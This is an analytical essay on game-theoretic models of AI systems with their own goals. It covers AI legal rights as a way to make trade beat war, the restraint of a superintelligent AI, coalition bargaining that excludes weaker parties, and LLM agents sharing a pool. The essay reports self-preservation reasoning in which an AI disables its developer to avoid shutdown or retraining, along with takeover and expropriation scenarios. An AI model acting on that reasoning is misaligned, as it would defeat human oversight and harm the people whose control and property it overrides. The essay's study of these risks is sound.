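Gauthier recognised that a party sure to lose a fight may still have something to trade. Two recent papers apply this idea to AI systems that pursue their own goals. In one, a lawyer and a philosopher argue that giving AIs legal rights would make trade more beneficial than war. In the other, an economist argues that an AI might choose not to take everything even if no government could punish it.

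### Why each side does best by attacking

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from today's law, under which an AI system is the property of the company that made it. If the system's goals differ from the company's, the company has good reason to switch it off or retrain it. The AI could not pursue its goals after that, so it has reason to disable the company and anyone who would help the company. Salib and Goldstein treat humans as one player and AIs as the other. An attack means an attempt to disempower the other side for good, since an enemy that recovers could strike back. The table gives the AIs' payoff first:

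| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, just as F and W did by hiring lawyers. Both therefore attack and get 1,000, although each could have had 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The figures are invented, but their ranking reflects the assumptions that a winner gains the loser's resources, that fighting destroys some of them, and that attacking is better than defending.

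Threatening AIs with punishment would not help, because they already expect humans to shut them down. A right not to be deleted might help a little. If it raised the AIs' payoff from working for humans to 1,500 and left humans with 3,500, AIs would rather obey than fight for 1,000. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would be too little to share, because AIs need more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000. AIs might also doubt that humans would keep honouring a right that only costs humans money.

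### How small trades could change the game

Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations can. An AI could not benefit from a contract if anyone could confiscate what it earned, or threaten to destroy it unless it accepted worse terms.

A contract not to attack would be useless, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small deals, such as a vaccine design in return for computing time. In Salib and Goldstein's example, each side gets 1 without a deal and 3 if both complete one. A side that takes what it was promised and gives nothing back gets 5, so neither trusts the other enough to trade without an enforceable contract. Such a contract cuts the cheat's payoff to 2 through damages and legal costs, so both sides do best by keeping the deal.

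A successful attack earns the stronger AI 5,000 but ends trade. A single trade earns each side only 3, but if trading continues, each side has earned 5,001 after 1,667 trades.

In that total, a distant trade is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would generally just mean that more trades are needed. But if each trade is worth only a fraction *d* of the one before, even an endless series is worth no more than 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, an AI would have to value a gain a year from now at more than about 80% of the same gain today. A 0.1% daily risk that trade would end for good would be enough to make attacking more attractive.

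The model also fixes an attacker's total at 5,000, however much it earned from trade before attacking. If an AI could keep those earnings, it would compare an attack only with future trades, so it would keep trading only while it expected at least 1,667 more of them. An AI that expected to stop needing people on a certain date would attack before then. Humans who expected this would have a reason to attack even earlier, as in Powell's account of shifting power.

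Even when trade is worth more than 5,000, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because neither side wants to be the only one that didn't attack. What an AI should do then depends on how likely it thinks a human attack is:

| Trades the AI expects | Value of trading | AI should trade if it thinks the chance of a human attack is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 0.1% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
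| 5,000 | 15,000 | 91% |

If trade is only slightly better than a successful attack, almost any suspicion leads to war. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant these rights early, before AIs can threaten anyone. Humans would then be giving up profits they could still keep, which would make their peaceful intentions easier to believe.

They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But the people in these studies had broadly similar abilities, so the results may not apply when one side doesn't need the other.

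### How much balance the argument assumes

The payoffs in the first table are the same for both sides. Salib and Goldstein say their argument is about AIs of "moderate power", which humans cannot reliably control but which would run a real risk in a war with humans. They count a wide range of abilities around the human level as moderate. They accept that rights would make no difference ("We are dead either way") if an AI needed nothing from people and could win a war with almost no losses.

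As with W's right to quiet, however, humans could deter an attack without being strong enough to win, if they could make it do the AIs more harm than good. Salib and Goldstein suggest an off switch that works some of the time, or a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if AIs took over. Most ordinary computing uses other hardware, so losing those chips might hurt AIs far more than people.

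Rights could also upset this balance. An AI that earned money could buy weapons, political influence or the means to make itself more capable, and attack once humans had no chance of winning. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AIs any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. They would also require reports on how AIs used computing power, and scale penalties to how far a violation moved an AI towards overwhelming power.

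They think rights would still reduce the danger overall, because an AI of moderate power would otherwise attack as soon as it was ready. This reply depends on the first table being right. If AIs without rights would stay peaceful anyway, perhaps because striking first brought little advantage, giving them wealth could add to the risk. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, an online essay that supports the same approach, concedes that the approach appears risky and would probably be very unpopular.

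### Four ways to restrain a stronger AI

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, considers what an AI would do as humans have less and less power over it. The AI wants to make paperclips and cares nothing for people, but people own the zinc it needs.

In the first case, a government can still punish the AI. The AI would rather steal the zinc than buy it, but it would rather buy it than steal it and be punished, so it buys if it expects the government to act. The government will act only if it expects to lose less by punishing the theft than by tolerating it. If punishment means a loss of 20, the government will respond to a theft that means a loss of 30 for people, but not to one that means a loss of 10. An AI could therefore get away with small thefts even if humans were strong enough to punish it.

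In the second case, no government can punish the AI, but other AIs of equal strength control other places. If the local AI takes everything, people move some of their production to a rival that takes less. The local AI can avoid this by taking only part of the zinc. Let *S* be its gain from taking everything now, *s* its gain in each period after that, and *T* what it can take in every period without driving people away. Its patience, *d*, is its discount factor per period.

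If the AI takes the smaller amount forever, it gets

*T* + *dT* + *d*²*T* + … = *T*/(1 − *d*).

If it takes everything at once, it gets *S* now and *s* in each later period, which is worth

*S* + *ds*/(1 − *d*).

Restraint pays if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − *d* gives *T* ≥ *S* − *dS* + *ds*, or

*d*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

The left side is the AI's loss in the next period from taking everything now, discounted to today's value. The right side is the extra it gains now. With *S* = 100, *T* = 40 and *s* = 10, the condition is 90*d* ≥ 60, so *d* must be at least 0.67.

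In the third case, one AI controls everything and people have nowhere to go. The same condition determines what the AI does. If it takes everything people have, its later income falls because they have less reason or ability to produce more zinc. A patient AI therefore taxes them and leaves them enough to keep working. It might even commit to a fixed tax rate if that led people to produce more.

The required patience changes a great deal with the other figures:

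| Taking everything now (*S*) | Steady tax (*T*) | Later income after taking everything (*s*) | Patience needed (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 10 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 40 | 10 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 70 | 10 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 40 | 30 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 40 | 40 | Never enough |

Restraint is easiest when the AI can tax heavily without discouraging production. In the last row, the AI earns as much after taking everything as it would from taxes, perhaps because its own machines can mine the zinc, so no amount of patience would protect people. Thompson rules out this case by assuming that *T* is larger than *s*.

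Thompson expects a very powerful AI to be patient, because it has backups and no natural lifespan. But such an AI could survive and still lose control, and if it expected a rival to overtake it soon, it would care less about the taxes it could collect next year.

In the fourth case there is no such future, since the AI has only one opportunity to deal with people. They move first and can produce either plenty of zinc or just enough for themselves. If they produce plenty, the AI takes it. If they produce little, there is almost nothing to steal, and the AI must either leave them alone or pay in advance for zinc they will make later. If the zinc is worth 50 to the AI after payment and its next-best use of the time is worth 40, it will pay in advance when its patience over the delay is at least 40/50, or 0.8. Thompson takes this case from a study of trade between bandits and producers in precolonial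 west central Africa.

| Case | What restrains the AI | What a restrained AI does | Do people agree to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Punishment | Buys | Yes |
| Rival AIs | People leaving | Takes part of what they make | No |
| One dominant AI | Lower future production | Taxes them | No |
| One opportunity | Nothing worth stealing yet | Pays in advance | Yes |

Only the first and last cases lead to voluntary trade. In the middle two, the AI never buys anything, because taking some of the zinc is always more profitable than paying for it. Competition between AIs limits how much they take, unless they agree to stop competing.

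Thompson's payoffs contradict his claim that people become worse off with each case. When the AI pays in advance, people receive the same top payoff as under an effective government. They do well because, in his model, the AI cannot force people to work and takes nothing back if they deliver. Outside the model, people would need to protect the payment by using it up or putting it out of the AI's reach, and a much stronger AI might be able to prevent both.

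He considers forced labour separately, arguing that a patient AI would give enslaved people food, healthcare and education when this raised their output, and would avoid cruelty that lowered it. This argument does not extend to people who cannot work, because the AI would gain nothing by keeping them alive.

### Why a better worker might still hire a worse one

In both papers, lasting restraint depends on people producing something the AI wants and would have to give up more to get another way. This could hold even if the AI were better than people at every job. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, while Betty, an accountant, would need an hour and charge $300. Alice should still hire Betty, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Betty has a comparative advantage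 in tax returns, which means she gives up less than Alice does to prepare one.

An AI is in Alice's position only if something limits how much work it can do. A commenter on the online post *AI alignment through comparative advantage* objects that a human mathematician has only so many hours to look for prime numbers, while an AI can run more copies of itself. Salib and Goldstein reply that every copy needs chips and electricity. If chips are scarce, an AI that uses one for a routine job gives up using it for something else.

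Suppose an AI can use a chip for an hour either to earn $100 from research or to control robots that make 10 repairs. In an hour, a person can either earn $1 from research or make one repair.

| | Research income per hour | Repairs per hour | Income given up per repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with one chip | $100 | 10 | $10 |
| Person | $1 | 1 | $1 |

Suppose an AI is 100 times better than a person at research but only 10 times better at repairs. Each repair costs the AI $10 in lost research and the person only $1, so both gain if the AI pays the person any price in between. At $5, the AI saves $5 on every repair and the person earns five times as much as before.

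This assumes that the person's repairs are as good as the AI's. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, an essay on strong AI, objects that AIs would work better as well as faster, and that few people would choose a human surgeon over a more reliable AI one. Repairs can have the same problem. If a person has a 1% chance of breaking a $500 machine, the expected damage is $5 per repair, which wipes out the AI's saving.

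### Why the wage may be too low to live on

Comparative advantage means that both sides can gain from trade, but it does not determine how they will divide the gain or whether the weaker side's income will cover food and rent. If many people compete for a few repair jobs, the wage may fall close to $1. Even if people bargained perfectly, the AI would never pay more for a repair than it would cost the AI to do it itself.

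That upper limit depends on what a chip can earn and how many repairs it can make:

| Research income from a chip per hour | Repairs an AI could make per hour | Highest hourly wage for a person |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10 | $10 |
| $100 | 100 | $1 |
| $1,000 | 100 | $10 |
| $10 | 100 | $0.10 |

Salib and Goldstein argue that the gains from trade generally grow as AIs become more capable, because an AI whose other work is more valuable loses more by making repairs, as happens between the second and third rows. But an AI that gets better at repairs will pay less for them, as in the second row. More plentiful chips could also lower the wage by reducing what each chip earns, as in the last row. So AI progress could raise or lower wages.

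The outlook is worse if people need the same scarce resource as the AI. Suppose energy limits what AIs can do, and an AI's robot uses 1 unit of energy for a repair. A person needs 3 units to stay alive while doing the same job. The AI will offer at most 1 unit for the repair, so nobody could live on the wage. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

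They expect things to go much better if chips are the limiting resource, since people don't need advanced AI chips to live. AIs could offer things that are easy for them to provide but matter a great deal to people, such as new medicines. A wage that looks trivial to an AI might make people rich. A very capable AI might also end an energy shortage by developing fusion power. These replies are plausible, but new medicines would not feed people if AIs also wanted the land that grows their food.

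Salib and Goldstein give several reasons human work might keep its value. People may remain better at some delicate manual jobs, and AIs trained on human writing might simply prefer people for certain tasks, though they call this speculative. If AI made most goods very cheap, slower human services could also take up a larger share of spending, as services did when farming and manufacturing became more efficient. AIs would have reason to tell people which jobs they would pay for, and perhaps to develop technology that made people better at those jobs.

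Even if a much stronger AI would still trade with people, workers may not be able to adapt fast enough. Salib and Goldstein point out that many American workers could not adapt when jobs moved to China in the early 2000s, and that AI might make skills obsolete within years rather than decades. They suggest that regulators could stop AIs from improving at some jobs that people still do well. That would protect wages, but people would lose the benefit of better work by AIs in those jobs.

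### Why trade does not protect what people own

Comparative advantage shows that two parties can both do better by trading than by leaving each other alone. A commenter on *Comparative advantage and AI*, another online post, points out that a strong party might do even better by killing the weaker one and taking its property, which the argument does not rule out.

Suppose an AI earns $12 a day by trading with a person who lives on land worth $20 a day to them. The AI could earn $30 a day by covering the land with solar panels. If it rented the land for $25, it would make $5 from the panels and $12 from continued trade, or $17 in all. Both sides would gain, and the land would go to its most productive use. But if the AI drove the person out, it would lose the trade and keep the whole $30. It will therefore pay rent only if seizing and holding the land would cost it more than $13 a day. The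 $12 of trade is not enough to protect the person unless the law can impose that cost. If it can, the person is safe and has a good income without working.

In the comments on the same post, one person claims that European colonists did not trade much with Native Americans, and another calls this "wildly mistaken". Even if the second commenter is right, that would not show that trade keeps the weak safe, since colonists took Native American land on a vast scale despite the trade.

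Salib and Goldstein accept that trade in resources would protect people only for a while. AIs might at first prefer to buy what people own, since a war would destroy some of it. Once AIs had bought everything they could use better than people could, people would have only their work to offer. In an online discussion of their article *AI rights for human safety*, a reader asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything, and the reply was that this depends largely on whether people keep an absolute or comparative advantage in producing something. People who sold land at a high price could live on the money for a long time, but only while their savings were safe from AIs that no longer needed people.

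Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example by polluting. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, as W could pay F for a quiet night, and that greater harm would give them more reason to raise the money. But greater harm wouldn't increase what they could pay, and they would have to offer something the AI wanted but couldn't make itself or take from them.

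## How deals among the strong can leave the weak out

A weak party may have something to offer a single strong party. When there are several strong parties, they can also deal with each other, so the weak party has to add something to an agreement that would work without it.

### What each group can make

Suppose agents A, B and C can pool their work. Each makes nothing alone. A and B together make 90, C and either A or B make 20, and all three make 100. A coalition is a group whose members have a binding agreement with each other, and its value is the most they can make without anyone else's help.

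The efficient outcome is for all three to work together. But A and B will join a three-way deal only if they get at least 90 between them, because they could make that much without C. C can therefore get at most 10. In economics, the "core" is the set of divisions that no group could improve on by leaving. Here the core includes a division of 45, 45 and 10, but also one of 50, 50 and 0.

The Shapley value divides the total according to what each party contributes. Each party's share is the average amount it would add on arrival if the three arrived one at a time in random order. C adds nothing if it comes first, 20 if it comes second and 10 if it comes last, so its share is 10. A and B get 45 each. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) proposes the Shapley value as a basis for sharing rewards among self-interested language-model agents, though it acknowledges that contributions are hard to measure directly.

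Nash's solution can also take coalitions into account. *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) maximises the product of everyone's gains, but treats what a group could get by leaving as a minimum that the deal must meet. Outside options worked the same way in the negotiation between F and W. With equal weights and no such minimum, A, B and C would get 33.3 each. Because A and B together must get at least 90, they get 45 each and C gets 10.

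### When C owns something worth taking

Suppose C also owns a machine worth 30 to whoever holds it. If the law protects C's ownership, C has 30 even without a deal. If it doesn't, A and B can seize the machine together, but C can keep it if either of them sides with C. The table assumes that seizing it costs nothing.

| | C owns nothing | The law protects C's machine | A and B can seize it |
|---|---|---|---|
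| Value of A and B together | 90 | 90 | 120 |
| Value of all three | 100 | 130 | 130 |
| C's share in the core | 0 to 10 | 30 to 40 | 0 to 10 |
| C's Shapley value | 10 | 40 | 20 |

Under the law, A and B get between 90 and 100 from a deal with C. If they seize the machine and leave C out, they get 120, so they gain by excluding C. If C then stops working with them, 10 of the possible 130 is lost. But if C has no better choice than to keep working for a small payment, the total stays at 130 and the outcome is efficient, although C has lost almost everything.

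To protect C, the law must make A and B lose more from the seizure than they gain. They gain 30 if C claims the whole benefit of the three-way deal, and 20 if C leaves that benefit to them. C can therefore make itself a little safer by claiming less of the benefit.

In the last column, C's Shapley value is more than the core allows. A judge who followed the Shapley value would award C 20 and leave A and B with 110, but A and B could get 120 by ignoring the judge. Dividing the gains according to contribution may therefore require a court strong enough to impose the division.

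C could also try to break up the deal between A and B. If A and B share the 120 equally, each gets 60, and C can't offer A that much because A and C have only 50 between them. But if B demanded more than 70, A would be left with less than 50 and might side with C. This possibility limits how much B can demand, but it can help C only if B asks for more than 70.

### When two of three can take everything

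A majority can leave someone out without using force if the rules let it decide how to divide the money. *Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989) models legislators who each want as much as possible for their own district.

In a simple version, three members have 100 to divide. A random draw picks one to propose a division, and the others vote on it without amending it. If it fails, another draw follows a round later. Before each draw, every member expects a third of the money on average. If waiting a round barely reduces the money's value, a member will therefore vote for any proposal that gives it about 33. The proposer needs only one other vote, so it keeps 67, gives 33 to one partner and gives the third member nothing.

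With *n* members and a discount factor of *d*, each vote costs the proposer *d*/*n* of the money, and it must buy (*n* − 1)/2 votes. The course notes *Baron Ferejohn (1989)* give the proposer's share as

1 − *d*(*n* − 1)/(2*n*).

In a group of 101 patient members, the proposer keeps just over half, 50 members get about 1% each, and the other 50 get nothing. This split is efficient because no money is wasted.

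No division in this game is in the core, because two members can always gain by agreeing on a different one. After a split of 67, 33 and 0, the excluded member could offer 40 to the member who got 33. The deal holds only because the vote ends the bargaining. Before the draw, each member has the same chance of being left out. But if two members agree to support each other every time, the third loses every vote, even though it has the same voting rights as the others.

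People in experiments do form such majorities. Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002) found that groups moved towards the smallest winning coalition when members had to vote on a proposal as it stood. When members could amend proposals, delays were longer and divisions were more equal. *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol* describes experiments in which proposers were reluctant to give a partner as little as the theory predicts. That reluctance raises the partner's share but doesn't help anyone outside the coalition.

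### Why a weak partner can be attractive

In some cases it is the strongest party that ends up outside. Two sociologists studied this in groups of three, Theodore Caplow in *A Theory of Coalitions in the Triad* (1956) and William Gamson in *A Theory of Coalition Formation* (1961). Gamson assumed that partners expect to divide a prize in proportion to the resources each brings. Suppose A has 45 votes, B has 35 and C has 20, so that any two of them have a majority:

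| Coalition | A's share | B's share | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| A and C | 69% | 0% | 31% |
| B and C | 0% | 64% | 36% |

A and B would each rather join C than each other, because C asks for less. C prefers B to A for the same reason, so B and C join and A gets nothing. Caplow assumed instead that each party wants to control the others, but he also expected C to be in the winning pair.

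This depends on C asking for little. C's 20 votes are as useful as A's 45, since any two of the three can win. If C's agent realised this, it could ask for as much as A does, and then nobody would have a reason to prefer C. Dividing the gains in proportion to votes can still make sense in larger groups, where several small voters can replace one big one. Snyder, Ting and Ansolabehere (2001) analysed a game much like Baron and Ferejohn's and found that voters with low weights are typically perfect substitutes for voters with higher weights. Each voter's power is then proportional to its weight, so weak voters don't accept less per vote than strong ones.

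C must also have something to offer that the others lack. If A had 60 votes, it could win alone, and C's willingness to accept a small share wouldn't matter. In the production example, C would also accept a small share, but it adds only 10 to what A and B can already make.

A weak party can sometimes improve its terms by waiting. *Binding Agreements II* (Ray, 2006) gives an example with one weak agent and three strong ones. Two strong agents can make 100 together, a strong agent and the weak one can make 50, and no larger group makes anything. If the weak agent approaches a strong one first, it has to offer nearly 50, because the strong agent could get that much from another strong partner. If it waits until two of the strong agents have paired off, the third can work only with the weak agent, and the two split the 50 equally.

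### Why agents may form a smaller coalition that makes less

According to the Coase theorem, A, B and C should make the 100 together, because 100 is more than 90. *A Noncooperative Theory of Coalitional Bargaining* (Chatterjee, Dutta and colleagues, 1993) showed that this can fail even when everyone knows every coalition's value and anyone can make an offer.

In a version of their model that Ray sets out, one agent proposes a coalition and a division of what it makes. If every member accepts, they leave with the money and the others carry on without them. The first to refuse makes the next proposal, after a delay that lowers the value of any deal. With a discount factor of 0.9, the production example gives these results, rounded to one decimal place:

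| First proposer | Coalition | A gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A and B | 47.4 | 42.6 | 0 |
| B | A and B | 42.6 | 47.4 | 0 |
| C | All three | 42.6 | 42.6 | 14.7 |

A could make another 10 by including C. But C could then refuse A's offer and propose its own deal next, in which it would get 14.7. That is worth 13.3 to C now, so A would have to give C 13.3 to gain 10. A therefore makes its offer only to B, and C never gets the chance to refuse. The same happens at any discount factor between 0.125 and 1.

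C would rather have 5 than nothing, but A has no reason to believe that C would accept 5 once in the negotiation. C might get in by giving up its power to make counter-offers. For example, C's principal could publish a simple program that accepts any positive amount and never proposes anything. A would then gain by including C, though it would have no reason to give C much.

Ray proves a general rule for patient agents when merging separate groups always creates more value. The efficient deal is certain to form, whoever proposes first, only if no smaller coalition has a higher value per member than the whole group. Any member of a proposed coalition can refuse and become the proposer, which pushes the shares towards equality, so a proposer looks for the coalition with the highest value per member. In the example, that coalition is A and B, who average 45, while all three agents average 33.3.

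Groups of AI agents could easily fail this test. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) models how language-model agents choose partners. In its model, the group of all agents covers more skills than smaller groups but has a lower value per member, because larger groups are harder to coordinate.

Equally strong parties can leave someone out in the same way. In *The Efficiency Principle in Non-Cooperative Coalitional Bargaining*, Okada gives an example where any two of three agents can make 90 together, and all three can make 100. The first proposer picks one partner, keeps 60 and gives the partner 30. All three would be better off with a split of 64, 32 and 4, but the third agent would refuse the 4 because it could expect 30 on average if bargaining went another round.

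Okada then lets the pair renegotiate. Their first agreement stays in force, and they bring in the third agent if all of them gain. This guarantees that the agents eventually reach an efficient coalition, but it doesn't make the division equal:

| | First proposer | First partner | Third agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No renegotiation | 60 | 30 | 0 | 90 |
| Renegotiation | 63.3 | 33.3 | 3.3 | 100 |

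The third agent gets a third of the last 10 and none of the first 90. Patient agents have a reason to start with a small coalition even though they know it will grow, because the proposer can demand a larger share from its partner in return for including it from the start. An AI company that expected to need a rival's cooperation later could likewise do better by first making a deal that excludes the rival.

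More unequal power can also remove the inefficiency. If only A can make proposals and the others can only accept or refuse, A will include everyone. B and C would get nothing by refusing, so A can keep almost the whole 100 and gains by making the total as large as possible. Ray observes that this may be unwelcome on equity grounds. C is in the coalition but still gets almost nothing.

### Coalitions of the weak

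The weak can form coalitions too. Krier imagines a factory that plans to increase its emissions, and 10,000 residents whose AI agents join forces "in a nanosecond" and name one price for their consent, as a union would. He expects this to help scattered groups most, because a few large companies can already coordinate without AI.

Lee points out that a union can be valuable even if it produces nothing itself. Suppose an employer makes 100 with either of two workers and 120 with both. If the workers bargain separately, the employer can threaten to drop either one and still make 100, so neither worker can get more than 20 in the core. If they bargain together, the employer makes nothing without them. An equal split of the 120 between the employer and the union then gives the union 60, or 30 per worker. A similar coalition of residents would stop the factory from playing them off against each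 other.

The residents also need a legal right that the factory wants. Suppose the emissions are worth 1,000,000 to the factory and cost each resident 60, or 600,000 in total. If the residents can refuse the emissions, splitting the surplus equally with the factory gives them 800,000, or 80 each. If the factory already has the right to pollute, they have nothing to sell. They might try to pay the factory for cleaner air, but each would rather let the others pay, even if their agents can communicate quickly. And if the factory could move to one of several similar towns, the towns' residents would have to compete with each other, which could push the price down to about 600,000.

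A coalition of 10,000 also needs a way to decide. If every member must agree, a few can hold out for more, as they could when F wanted to expand. If a majority is enough, the factory can pay 5,001 residents 61 each, about 305,000 in all, and leave the other 4,999 with the pollution and no money. It would do this even if the emissions were worth only 400,000 to it, less than the 600,000 the residents lose. It might even pay less than 61, because a resident who expects the others to sell would take almost anything rather than end up in the unpaid half.

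Krier's bargaining club reduces this danger because every member receives the same price. But the factory could still approach residents before they joined the club, or offer some a separate deal afterwards. To prevent that, the residents would have to commit to selling only through the club, and a court would have to enforce the commitment. The equal votes Krier proposes for community questions could also let a majority put the costs on a minority.

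Forming coalitions faster therefore seems most useful to people who already have a secure right and mainly need to find each other, and much less useful to people whom the other side can ignore. Easier coordination also helps strong agents join forces, including against the weak. A few companies could already join forces this way, but a large number of separate AI systems might not be able to without easier coordination.

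### Whether AIs would leave humans out

Suppose A and B are AIs that pursue their own goals and C is humanity. Matthew Barnett thinks law could let all of them compromise, even if their abilities differ greatly. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, he expects such AIs either to try to escape human control or to seek legal freedoms like those Salib and Goldstein propose. He argues that AIs with these freedoms could earn money and buy what they want without the risks of a takeover. People could live on what they own even if nobody needed their work.

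Critics reply that avoiding a war does not guarantee humans a good deal. If the AIs were sure to win, humans would rather hand over most of their property than fight. Both sides would be better off than in a war, but the AIs could make another demand the next day.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AIs would not need to include humans in their laws. In their analogy, nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen in his own barn concludes that he will steal from his neighbours. Two AIs could likewise take our property and respect each other's, without either thinking the other untrustworthy. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. They predict that the humans in the city would soon hold nearly all the power, though they don't claim to know how the arrangement would end.

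*Won't AIs need the rule of law?* makes a technical argument that AIs could trust each other in ways that exclude humans. They might inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that others could verify their honesty, or jointly build a new AI to represent them all. Humans could not safely join such a deal, because they could not tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them.

*The case for AI property rights* gives the most developed reply. It is by Guive Assadi, who works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. Assadi argues that taking all human property would set a precedent, and that each AI would then fear being next. He doesn't assume that AIs would want human labour. He compares the situation to that of Alaska, whose wealth he puts at roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution, win any war and divide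 the money. He thinks they don't, mainly because nobody's property would be safe afterwards.

Assadi also cites the Bolsheviks' seizure of property after 1917. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, he says industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. But Russia was also in a civil war, and the Bolsheviks took property from the people who ran the farms and factories. Taking it from people who produced nothing might not reduce output in the same way.

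The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, raised a similar objection. If the weakest AIs still did useful work, the others could adopt a rule that only useless parties lose their property, and the weak AIs would then have no reason to fear being next. Assadi replied that every AI will become obsolete as newer ones improve, and by then it will have property to lose. He added that if upgrades could keep old AIs useful, they might do the same for humans. Filan thought AIs would be easier to modify than humans, because engineers can record how an AI was trained and examine its internal workings.

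However, Assadi's argument requires that the AIs that fear the precedent can also stop the others. In an invented example, human property is worth 30 and each of three AIs owns 100. Taking the human property raises each AI's chance of later losing everything, and raises it most for the weakest AI.

| AI | Increase in the risk of being next | Expected loss | Result if all three share the 30 | Result if only the middle and strongest share it |
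|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 40% | 40 | −30 | −40 |
| Middle | 14% | 14 | −4 | +1 |
| Strongest | 2% | 2 | +8 | +13 |

If seizing humans' property requires all three AIs, the weakest and the middle AI refuse, and humans are safe. But if two are enough, the middle and strongest AIs can share the property and both gain. The weakest AI, which has the most reason to defend humans, is also the least able to protect them.

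The value of human property matters too. If it were worth only 3, the middle AI would lose by joining a seizure even if it received all of it. Humans would then be in danger only if the strongest AI could act alone. So if AIs become very rich compared with people, even a small fear of the precedent could protect us. This supports Barnett and Assadi, provided that the AIs give up little by letting humans keep their property and that no single AI can seize everything.

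The dispute over mutual inspection is about whether it could lower the risk figures in the table. If the middle AI could verify that the strongest would only take from humans, its own risk would fall to zero and it would have good reason to join in. Assadi doubts that AIs could verify this, because neural networks are hard to interpret and one party could hide a flaw in a jointly built AI. Current systems do have these problems, but Yudkowsky and Soares are discussing AIs that might redesign themselves to be easier to inspect. Inspection could also be imperfect, as long as it reassured enough of the strong AIs.

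A clear boundary between strong and weak AIs could reassure the strong ones, without any inspection, that they won't be treated like the weak. American slavery lasted for generations while white Americans held secure property and had little reason to fear that the same rules would apply to them. Assadi's strongest counterexample is that Amazon doesn't take the stock of a man selling ice cream on a beach, even though it is far better organised than he is. But Amazon and the ice cream seller are both subject to a state stronger than either of them, and nothing guarantees that the AIs would be.

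Some historical cases are also difficult for Assadi's argument. He describes how Andrew Jackson's administration drove the Cherokees from their land despite treaties with the federal government, and argues that this harmed the United States because other tribes became less willing to trust American offers. Even if he is right, the prospect of losing that trust didn't save the Cherokees. He also accepts that total expropriation may have served the colonists' interests in Tasmania, where the two societies shared no institutions.

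Assadi concludes that humans would be safest if many kinds of AI developed gradually within the existing economy. He accepts that his argument fails if one AI quickly overtakes everyone else, because that AI would have no other agents to worry about. He puts the chance of a software-driven intelligence explosion at 5% to 10%, based on evidence he calls extremely noisy. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is hard to say whether a single AI would come to dominate, and add that several AIs might merge or build one successor.

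Assadi also questions why coalitions would divide AIs from humans when they could include both. Weak AIs might side with people against stronger AIs, just as B and C joined against A when any two of them had a majority. He warns that denying AIs rights would make a division between AIs and humans more likely. But people would be included in a mixed coalition only if they brought something to it, such as control of chip factories, votes that the AIs had to respect, or the ability to inflict serious losses on anyone who attempted a seizure.

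## Experiments with groups of AI agents of unequal power

The arguments about whether strong AI agents would exclude weak ones rest mostly on game theory and history. A few experiments now test parts of the question by putting three or more players in a group and giving some of them an advantage.

### A shared pool with a king

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, had four copies of the same language model share a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds. In each round, every agent could take up to $30. Whatever they left then doubled, up to $120. If they left less than $12, the pool was gone for good. The agents could therefore take $15 each, or $60 in total, every round and the pool would refill.

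In each round, an agent earned a third of what it took plus a quarter of the total that all four agents left. Taking one more dollar gained it 33 cents and lost it 25, a net gain of about 8 cents, but cost the other three agents 75 cents in total. The group would earn the most, $1,440 over twelve rounds, if nobody took anything.

Borah compared four sets of rules:

- **Equal agents:** All four choose at the same time.
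- **Boss:** Three workers choose first. The boss sees what they took and then chooses, with the same $30 limit.
- **King:** Three peasants choose first, with the $30 limit. The king sees what they took and can then take everything that remains.
- **King who may misreport:** The king first announces how much is in the pool. The peasants see only this figure, and they know it may be false.

The table shows how many of the five runs under each set of rules lasted all twelve rounds.

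| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who may misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-4.1 Fast | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

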